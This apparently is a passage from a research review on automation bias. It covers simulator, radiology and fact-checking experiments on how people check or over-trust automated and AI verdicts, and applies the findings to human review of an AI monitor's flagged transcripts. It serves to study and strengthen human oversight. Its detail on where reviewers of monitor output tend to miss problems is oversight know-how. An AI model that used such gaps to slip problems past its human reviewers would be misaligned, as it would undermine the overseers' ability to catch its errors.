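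Despite these doubts, the finding suggests that a complete click record does not prove that someone checked properly. It would be more informative to measure how long people spent on the contradictory evidence, or to ask them what it showed.

It also suggests where to look for remedies. Most of these students had either not opened the evidence or not absorbed it. Few had weighed it against the aid and sided with the aid, so teaching them to give the evidence more weight would have helped little.

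The share of people who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis varied widely between experiments. In the 2012 experiments by Manzey and colleagues, it was 43% in the first and 20% among students in the second who had not seen the aid fail before. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported 74% in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. About 80% of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis in that experiment had checked incompletely, compared with 39% in the first 2012 experiment. Because the results differed this much between versions of a single simulation, it would be unwise to use any of these percentages to predict errors in another kind of work.

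### What experience of failure changes

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had seen only correct diagnoses. An early failure also improved checking. In the longer sessions, students who had seen one opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others.

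The effect on checking lasted for the whole two-hour session. The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure, then slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to check almost everything.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more common. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, and three of 22 when it came after 20. The numbers are too small to show that a longer run protects people, but they do not support the idea that each uneventful case makes the next check more careless. Manzey and colleagues point out that a laboratory has to compress into hours a process that may take months or years at work.

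Bahner and colleagues examined whether learning about one kind of failure protects people against another. They warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, about half of the students also experienced two failures in which the aid gave no alarm, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed. In the later test, the aid gave no alarm for two of 14 faults and a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

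When everything seemed normal, students who had experienced silent failures opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only received the warning. At the first silent failure in the test, 18% of the first group missed the fault, compared with 80% of the warning-only group. At the second, 18% missed it in one group and 22% in the other. The warning-only group seems to have learned from a single silent failure what it had not learned from the warning. The percentages are imprecise because the analysis included only 23 students, but the difference at the first failure is too large to attribute easily to chance.

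Experiencing silent failures in training did not help the students catch the wrong diagnosis. With or without that experience, they opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and about three quarters of them followed the wrong one. Conversely, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found in 2006 that experiencing wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them monitor the system more while the aid was silent. People apparently learn that a particular function can fail, rather than that the aid as a whole is unreliable.

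Students' checking habits mattered more than the training in this case. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, when the aid was still right, compared with 49% among those who followed it. So it was possible to see who was at risk before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

### Silence, alarms and crying wolf

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish reliance from compliance. An operator who relies on an alarm does not look for faults while it is quiet, and an operator who complies with it acts when it sounds. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, and too much compliance leads to commission errors.

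If reliance and compliance were fully independent, missed faults would reduce only reliance and false alarms would reduce only compliance. The Berlin results fit this pattern, although they concern an aid that gives diagnoses as well as alarms. Researchers still disagreed about whether the two were independent when Bahner and colleagues wrote in 2008.

False alarms can make people comply too little. Each one takes some effort and gives the operator more reason to expect that the next will be false. Eventually they respond late or not at all, even when the alarm is real. The National Academies slides call this the "cry wolf" effect and treat it as the opposite of complacency, since operators trust the automation less than it deserves.

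Because of this effect, making a monitor more sensitive can lead operators to respond to fewer real faults. Suppose a monitor detects 90 of 100 real faults and the operator responds to 95% of its alarms, so that about 86 real faults receive attention. Engineers then make the monitor more sensitive, and it detects 99 of the faults but produces many more false alarms. The operator starts to respond to only 60% of all alarms. If the operator can't tell which alarms are real, only about 59 of the faults now receive attention.

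Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) report in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that experiments with alerting systems have found false alarms harm people's use of automation more than misses do. One plausible reason is that an operator who investigates a false alarm always learns that it was false, whereas a miss may go unnoticed and leave the operator's opinion of the system unchanged.

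### Wrong advice, missing advice and fuller automation

Wickens and colleagues asked a similar question about aids that give advice. Participants controlled a simulated environmental process, some with an aid and some without. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then, without warning, gave either no advice or wrong advice.

Wrong advice and missing advice both made diagnosis slower and less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while missing advice mainly slowed people down. Wickens and colleagues interpret the effect of wrong advice as automation bias and the effect of missing advice as complacency, and conclude that automation bias is the bigger problem. They recommend that aids indicate when their advice is less certain.

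Missing advice may be fairly harmless only when people can tell that it is missing. An operator who expects a diagnosis and sees none has a reason to start working on the problem, but has no such reason when an alarm fails to sound. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students who had only received a warning missed the first fault that set off no alarm.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The more of a task automation takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more harm it does when it fails.

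Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder tested how pilots handled ice on the aircraft. One automated aid only identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid despite contradictory physical cues from the aircraft. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response.

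The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference. One version of the aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated version carried out the actions once the operator confirmed them. The wrong diagnosis misled six, seven and five users respectively, out of 14 in each group. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. However, people with the most automated version accepted correct diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds rather than 28, and were more likely to skip the laborious test interventions that the hardest faults required.

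In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, operators with the most automated aid spent longer on cross-checks than those who had to carry out repairs themselves. The aid carried out a repair by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. This fixed wait may explain the result better than the degree of automation does, because operators could not save time by approving quickly.

Evidence that people lose the skill to oversee automation was limited. After two hours with an aid, students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment diagnosed faults by hand as accurately as before, and faster. But students whose aid had carried out the actions for them became slightly worse at physically controlling the system to keep the oxygen level stable, while the other aided students improved with practice. They had stopped using that skill, whereas in most versions of the task students still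 used their diagnostic skill whenever they checked the aid.

Professional pilots had these problems too. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment by Riley in which pilots could choose whether to let automation do a task. A third of them kept using it the whole time it was failing. Skitka mentions a NASA simulator study, run alongside the student experiments, in which two-person pilot crews also showed automation bias. Manzey and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which pilots looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode but still mistook the mode, like the students who opened a reading without taking it in.

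### Instructions, partners and warnings about bias

Skitka's report also covers an experiment on remedies for automation bias, using the same joystick task and a similarly fallible aid. Some of its 144 students worked alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some were told that they must and were also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

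Neither the on-screen reminder nor a second crew member reduced errors of either kind. Students who had to verify followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 among students who could verify but didn't have to. Explaining the two kinds of error lowered the average to 2.59, about a third below 3.84, but had no effect on omission errors.

The second crew member's failure is a little less surprising given that the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the screen, so both people in each pair were busy. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In one such experiment, people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone. Two reviewers who each expect the other to catch a mistake may therefore provide less protection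 than two who work independently.

Experiencing a failure appears to reduce errors more than instructions do. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, seeing one wrong diagnosis cut later errors by more than three quarters among students who had all been warned that the aid could be wrong. The tasks differ too much to compare this result directly with Skitka's training, but Bahner and colleagues compared experience with a warning in a single experiment and found a similar advantage for experience, at least for the first silent failure. These results qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. Training that included a real failure reduced errors considerably but did not eliminate them, and it helped only with the kind of failure it included.

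Employers might instead try to select people who are less prone to complacency. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item questionnaire to measure this tendency, which asks, for instance, whether people save time by using cash machines rather than a bank teller. Gawron describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students completed the questionnaire and then monitored an automated system while doing two manual tasks. Students with high scores for complacency potential were worse at monitoring the automation, but also at steering, which they did entirely by hand. The students' scores correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure of everyday lapses such as overlooking road signs. The questionnaire may therefore mostly identify people who are inattentive in general.

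## Experiments on reading medical images with computer prompts

People in the simulator experiments watched a constantly changing process for faults. Radiologists instead work through separate cases, as reviewers in a monitoring pipeline do. Many use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious-looking areas of a scan, usually with a box. This mark, called a prompt, corresponds to the AI's verdict in a monitoring pipeline. The radiologist sees the prompt, examines as much of the rest of the scan as seems necessary, and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

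Reading medical images with computer prompts is closer in form to reviewing flagged content than any other laboratory task. Biopsies or years of follow-up can establish the right answer for each scan, so researchers can count both missed cancers and needless recalls. They can also select scans on which the software is wrong, or invent the prompts themselves. Because a scan has a definite area, an eye-tracking camera can record how much of it the reader searched.

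### Early experiments

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) showed 60 sets of mammograms (breast X-rays) to professional readers. Half of the sets contained a cancer, and the software's output was wrong for about half of those cancers, an unusually large share. The 20 readers who saw the prompts caught fewer cancers than 19 others who worked without them. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark. Alberdi and colleagues compared errors with and without prompts, but did not measure how readers searched the images. Different people read with and without prompts, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups.

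*When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) measured search and errors with and without computer prompts. The researchers tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they looked for a target hidden in visual noise. The prompts marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In both experiments, people examined less of the image when they had prompts. When the prompts showed where a target might be, people also missed more of the unmarked targets than they did without prompts. When the prompts instead gave information about what an object was, people still searched less but did not miss reliably more.

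Mammography software has improved a lot since then, and some screening programmes now use AI to read scans. Newer experiments still show that a wrong prompt can mislead readers, although estimates of how often this happens vary.

### How readers respond to a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

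The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Moderate experience gave little protection, as radiologists in the middle group were right 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones. Accepting a wrong category is similar to accepting a severity of 3 for a session that should have been rated 9.

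Dratsch and colleagues measured errors but not how the radiologists searched the images, and nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The least experienced group's 60-point gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions therefore combines the help from the correct ones with the harm from the wrong ones. With 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones, these radiologists got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right overall, and the most experienced got about 71%. The experiment cannot show whether the suggestions lowered any group's overall accuracy, because it did not measure how each group would have scored without them.

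The system was also simulated, and it was wrong 30% of the time. Radiologists might learn to distrust a real system that failed so often, but a real system's mistakes may be more plausible than invented ones and so harder to notice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for doctors, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limitations. Sánchez thinks this evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

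Experience mattered more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. The AI had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 unaided readings, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study did not measure how readers searched the scans, and nine readers are too few to establish that experts are immune to false marks. Still, experts may find a false mark easier to reject than a wrong category, because they can inspect the place it marks.

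Other reports fall between these results. Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. As in the Berlin simulator, the rate seems to depend heavily on the details of the task.

Readers do not necessarily defer to AI more than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined mammograms that were read twice, first by either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Final accuracy was lower when AI read first (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy patients at the chosen threshold. The study did not measure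 how readers searched the images, and it had no comparison group without a first opinion.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a target more often when it is rare, even without any software. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Something similar happens in clinics. Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms with known cancers into the ordinary workload of trained readers, who missed 30% of the cancers.

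The leading explanation is that rarity changes when people stop looking and how much evidence they need before reporting a target. After many searches that find nothing, people give up sooner, and eye tracking shows that they more often fail to look at the target at all. They also become less willing to say that a target is present, so they may look straight at one and dismiss it. Many misses remain even when participants can correct slips, which is evidence against some researchers' suggestion that people simply get used to pressing the "absent" button.

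The effect is not necessarily a sign of complacency, since a rare problem justifies less searching. But a reader who has formed habits from hundreds of images with nothing to find may also stop searching too early when an image needs more time.

Filtering out items that are probably clean makes targets less rare, but a light filter changes little. In a Diagnostic Imaging article (2025), Wolfe points out that if 0.4% of screened people have the disease, filtering out half of the exams raises the proportion to only 0.8%. A content monitor filters much more heavily. In the earlier example, violations made up 0.1% of all items but about 15% of flagged ones. The rare-target effect should therefore be fairly mild for the flagged violation. It could be much stronger for a second problem that the verdict leaves out, if only one flagged item in 200 contains such a problem.

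Kunar reports that Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) found that incorrect prompts did more harm when targets were rare. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had untrained people look for rare cancers in mammograms, with and without prompts. Correct prompts helped people find more cancers. When a prompt marked the wrong place or a cancer had no prompt, they missed more cancers than people searching without the software. They were also more likely to misidentify a mass outside the prompt, so the prompt may have affected how they judged a mass after finding it. These experiments did not track people's eyes.

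### Showing the prompt later or on request

If an early prompt distorts the search, an obvious remedy is to let people examine the image first. Kunar tested this with students who had no medical background but had learned to recognise a few cancers. For each type of display, they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The prompt, a box drawn on the image, correctly marked 60 of the cancers, marked the wrong place on 20 images, and was absent from the other 20. A quarter of the 900 healthy images also had a box, so only about one box in five marked a cancer, a precision close to that of the 15% queue.

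Kunar compared concurrent display of the prompts with delayed and optional display. In the optional condition, students judged the image and could then ask to see the prompt. In both the delayed and optional conditions, they could change their answer after seeing the prompt.

| Experiment | Display | Cancers missed | False alarms on healthy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concurrent | 26% | 30% |
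| 1 | Optional | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | Concurrent | 29% | No reliable difference |
| 2 | Delayed | 21% | No reliable difference |

Students asked to see the optional prompt on only 34% of images, and they did not ask reliably more often when a cancer was present. They mostly worked without the prompt, which reduced false alarms but led to more missed cancers. Professionals with more at stake might use the option more. Drew, Guthrie and Reback awarded points for good performance and found that letting people request prompts reduced the harm from incorrect ones.

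Delaying the box reduced misses mainly when the box was in the wrong place. When it was in the right place, students missed 11% of cancers with the delay and 6% without it, though they saw the same box either way. Kunar suggests that some students had already answered "no cancer" and dismissed the prompt that contradicted them. A delay may make people rely less on the software but more on their own first answer.

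The students did not search thoroughly again on the second look. They took an average of 1.3 seconds to give their first answer and only half a second to give the second. Something similar may happen with trainee radiologists. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents read mammograms, then reassessed them after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they sometimes explained that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgment. However, these explanations do not directly measure how the residents searched the images.

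Whether a delay helps overall depends on how good the software is. Kunar's prompts correctly marked only 60% of the cancers. With better software, the extra misses on correctly marked cancers would matter more, and the reduction in misses on the others would matter less.

The experiment may also overstate the benefit of delayed display, because students said whether a cancer was present but not where it was. If a box in the wrong place persuaded someone to answer "cancer" when there was one elsewhere in the image, that answer still counted as finding it. Kunar thinks students may have taken a late box as a sign that they had missed something, in which case some of the improvement came from correct answers given for the wrong reason. By a measure that combines misses and false alarms, students were no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue with delayed display than with concurrent display.

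Kunar measured errors and response times but not eye movements, and no group worked without prompts, so it is unclear whether students who saw the prompts after a delay had first searched the whole image on their own. People who know that help is coming may search less carefully. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in non-experts. According to Kunar, the eye-tracking data showed that people covered less of the image before an expected prompt than when they had no software.

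Kunar argues that the low miss rate with delayed display counts against this worry. But her result shows only that delaying the prompt was better than showing it immediately, and people could still search less with either display than they would unaided. She recommends delayed display for all clinics, and the US Food and Drug Administration already requires readers to view the image alone first. For content reviewers, a randomised trial would be a better guide than an experiment with students.

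### Warnings and wording

Companies might instead keep the verdict on screen and warn reviewers that it can be wrong. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 40 people each, again without medical training. In the first, half the participants read that the prompts greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the prompts were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning had no detectable effect on misses or false alarms.

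The second experiment used a much stronger warning, which described the prompts as often incorrect and told people to ignore them. The comparison group was told to use them. Cancers appeared in half of the images. People who received the warning missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when it appeared on a healthy image. They did not miss more cancers when the box was right.

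Kunar and Watson repeated this experiment with cancers in only 10% of images. The warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reliably reduced misses. This resembles Skitka's result with the joystick task, where training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The strong warning has limited practical use, since a company that wants reviewers to ignore a verdict can hide it. Some of the benefit may also have come from telling the comparison group to rely on the prompts. People told to ignore the boxes still made more errors when the boxes were wrong. In the second experiment, the warned group took no longer than the other group (1.6 seconds per image on average, compared with 1.7), so there is no sign that the warning made people search longer. Kunar and Watson measured errors and response times but not gaze, and they had no group that worked without prompts.

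Medical training may not make warnings much more effective. A review for sonographers, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

A box may be hard to ignore because it catches the eye. If that is the only problem, a written message beside the image should do less harm. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this with 152 untrained participants in four groups. Each person judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Two groups saw a message only on images that the software flagged as suspicious, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two groups saw a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on those the software did not flag.

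The messages still influenced people's answers. False alarms were more common when a message wrongly indicated a cancer, and overall, people missed more cancers that the software had not flagged than cancers that it had. The exception was the group that saw "Cancer Likely" on only some images, which missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones for no clear reason. The overall difference in misses was greater when every image had a message. For transcript review, this suggests that a summary ending in "no other problems found" could be riskier than one that doesn't mention the rest of the transcript.

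People missed the fewest cancers when they saw the definite message, "Cancer Present", on suspicious images only. The softer message, "Cancer Likely", did not help. It appeared on every flagged image and so did not show which flags were doubtful, which means this result does not contradict the advice of Wickens and colleagues that aids should indicate when they are less certain. Patterson and Kunar measured only errors and had no baseline without messages.

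### What radiologists look at

Eye tracking can show whether prompts make professionals search less, but the results differ. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British study that compared reading colon scans with and without CAD. The prompts drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner, but readers also spent longer on each scan.

In a larger study of mammograms, radiologists searched less of the breast with AI and performed better. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. With AI, the radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%, and looked at the suspicious area for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4. Total reading time hardly changed. Their ability to rank cancers as more suspicious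 than healthy cases improved from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Gommers and colleagues describe this as more efficient search. That seems fair for the test set as a whole, but the overall score combines images the AI got right with images it got wrong. Readers could improve on most images and still miss more of the cancers that the AI failed to mark.

In a pilot study, by contrast, radiologists searched longer and covered more of the lungs when a computer marked suspected lumps with boxes. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. A lump in the lung was visible on 120 of the X-rays, and a correct box marked it on 96 of these. On those 96, the radiologists looked at the lump 1.3 seconds sooner with the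 box. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

But Matsumoto and colleagues limited their main eye-movement analysis to correctly boxed lumps, so it does not show how people search when the software has missed something. The order of the sessions is also a problem because radiologists always read without boxes the second time, when they may have become quicker or less interested, like the advert reviewer whose unaided reviews became much faster.

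Averaging the errors hides large differences between the radiologists. Twelve X-rays showed a lump but had no boxes. One radiologist got eight of these right unaided but only two with the software. The other two did slightly better with the software, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. Together, the three got 20 of 36 readings right without the software and 17 with it, and the fall came entirely from the first radiologist. This radiologist was also the fastest, typically spending about 5 seconds on a correctly boxed image while the others spent 13 or more. The same person got only two of 12 healthy X-rays with a false box right, compared with seven unaided.

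*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes a British experiment that tracked the eyes of 10 experienced breast-screening readers as they judged 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI. The researchers chose many cases that the AI had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers unaided but only 39% with AI. This is the clearest evidence here that professionals can overlook problems they would otherwise find, because the software was real and the same people read the same cases both ways.

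For the cancers that the AI missed, readers also made fewer eye fixations per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems small beside the loss of almost half of the cancers that readers had caught unaided, and the rate doesn't show whether they looked at the cancer itself. Some may have looked at it and decided that it was harmless, much as the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in.

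The order of the sessions complicates this study too, but in the opposite direction. If people search less the second time they see a set of images, prompts would appear to increase search in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues and reduce it in the one by Taib and colleagues, as both groups found. But order alone cannot easily explain the British result, because eye movements changed only in cases where the AI was wrong.

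False prompts did not make the British readers recall more healthy patients. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with AI, while individual fixations became slightly shorter. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, on which six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did after seeing three AI prompts, which had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured readers, and a low severity score on a flagged transcript could reassure reviewers in the same way.

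## Experiments on checking text, documents and code with an AI verdict

A radiologist can take in much of an image at a glance, but someone checking a written claim, a company report or a computer program has to find the relevant passage, read it and work out what it means. This search takes longer, and researchers mostly measure it by what people open and how long they spend. These tasks resemble transcript review more closely than radiology does, because the reviewer compares the AI's verdict with a written record. However, most participants in these experiments were online workers or students rather than professional reviewers.

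### Effort and the AI's confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how an AI's verdict changes the effort people put into fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could look things up online, and every screen linked to a Google search on the subject. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy also raised their chance of winning $20.

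The 2024 experiment used GPT-4o, then a leading model, without web access. The AI's verdict was the probability that a statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true, and they checked that participants understood this.

In the main comparison, about 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight in each of five arms. In two arms, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged only the rest.

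| Verdict shown to people | Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | People | 68.9% |
| Exact probability | People | 72.3% |
| One of three rough probabilities | People | 72.5% |
| None | AI when confident, otherwise people | 74.7% |
| Exact probability | AI when confident, otherwise people | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%. Its verdict clearly helped when people had to judge every statement, and a rough verdict helped as much as an exact one. But when people judged only the uncertain statements, seeing the AI's probability made almost no difference. If the result carries over to platforms that remove the clearest violations automatically, those platforms could hide the monitor's score from reviewers with little loss of accuracy.

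When people judged every statement, those who saw the exact probability spent 44.6 seconds on each, about 8% less than the 48.3 seconds spent without it. They also reported using an outside source for 63% of statements, compared with 69% without the probability. The reduction was largest where the AI was confident.

| AI's probability that the statement was true | Change in time per statement | Change in reported use of outside sources |
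|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 percentage points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 percentage points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 percentage points |

The one-second change in the middle row is too small to distinguish from chance. People therefore saved effort mainly where a wrong verdict was least likely, as they should under the cost-benefit formula for checking.

This reduction in effort had little measurable effect on accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only what they had found out for themselves. Seeing the verdict lowered this figure by 2.7 percentage points for statements that the AI rated as probably false, but by only 0.1 points across all statements. The estimate assumes that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture all the relevant effort, so it would miss a participant who opened the same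 web page but read it less attentively.

The analysis also groups statements by how confident the AI was, rather than by whether it was right, so a few confident mistakes could have misled many people without changing these averages much.

People searched less when they saw the AI's verdict, but they still deferred to it too little. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had adopted its answer. The main reason was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and overconfidence was greatest among people who had not consulted an outside source. A reviewer who skips the search may therefore be relying on a hasty impression rather than following the AI.

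In a model of how people combined their own judgment with the AI's, correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. An earlier study led by Agarwal found the reverse among professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be warier of outside advice. If so, experienced moderators might behave more like the radiologists than like the online workers.

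Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua that found a larger change, in which more precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%.

AI fact-checkers have also improved since 2024. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web access, it matched the database's answer for 86.4% of them. Of the 20 apparent errors they examined, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database, so the model's real accuracy was probably higher. They estimate that the best policy would still send about 14% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over letting the AI decide everything. For this estimate, they assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

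A medical experiment showed a clearer connection between reduced search and errors. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for fictional patients in a simulated prescribing system. The system gave correct alerts in some cases, was wrong in others, and gave no alerts in the rest. Students could check a prescription by opening drug references, but fewer opened the relevant ones when the alerts were wrong than when there were no alerts. Students who did not open the references made more errors both when the system had failed to warn of a dangerous prescription (omission errors) and when it had raised a false alarm (commission errors).

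The comparison with no alerts is good evidence that the alerts made students search less. How many of the errors resulted from less searching is less certain, because students who open references may also be more careful or better informed in other ways. Unlike the fact-checkers, the students saw only whether there was an alert, not a probability, so they could not save their effort for the doubtful cases.

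### Labels, explanations and evidence

Many monitors also give reasons for their verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of this output help people. They built a model to check sentences in answers from Gemini, Google's language model. The checking model breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and labels the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the label.

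Across 1,918 sentences, the model's label was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an average online worker. But for the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among the workers was right 71.3% of the time. A pipeline would send these uncertain sentences to people, so Jain and colleagues used them to compare ways of displaying the output. Of their ten groups, which averaged 72 people each, one worked unaided and each of the others saw different parts of the output.

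| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's label was right | Accuracy when the AI's label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and labels | 86% | Significantly lower than unaided |
| All of these plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than unaided |

The reasoning and labels helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not reliably improve accuracy overall. Evidence alone was the only display that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. It produced a small gain when the AI was wrong, but that could easily be due to chance.

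A label shown with only a confidence score also reduced accuracy when it was wrong, even though the score was low for all these sentences and the researchers had told people in several places that the label could be wrong. A label alone also appeared to do some harm, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Another group saw two opposing arguments about each sentence, which neither helped nor harmed them. They may have ignored both.

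Showing evidence alone worked well partly because quotations can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified cases by the final label, not by the quality of the evidence. An AI that selected misleading quotations might do more harm. In transcript review, an evidence-only display could show the log lines that led to the flag without a summary or severity score. The reviewer would have to interpret those lines, but might still miss a second problem in lines the monitor did not select.

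In a later round with the same pool of workers, who had by then gained practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the evidence alone no longer made a reliable difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output with labels and confidence now made people less accurate overall. A display that helps new moderators could therefore make experienced ones less accurate, and a company that tests it only during training might not notice.

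Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing the AI's verdict on uncertain statements made almost no difference. Their figures combine cases in which the AI leaned the right way with cases in which it leaned the wrong way, so help in some could have offset harm in others. The verdicts also differed. People learn little from a probability of 55% and get no argument to believe, whereas the DeepMind model gave a definite label and often a written argument for it.

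*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages retrieved from other sources and found that people relied too much on explanations that were convincing but wrong.

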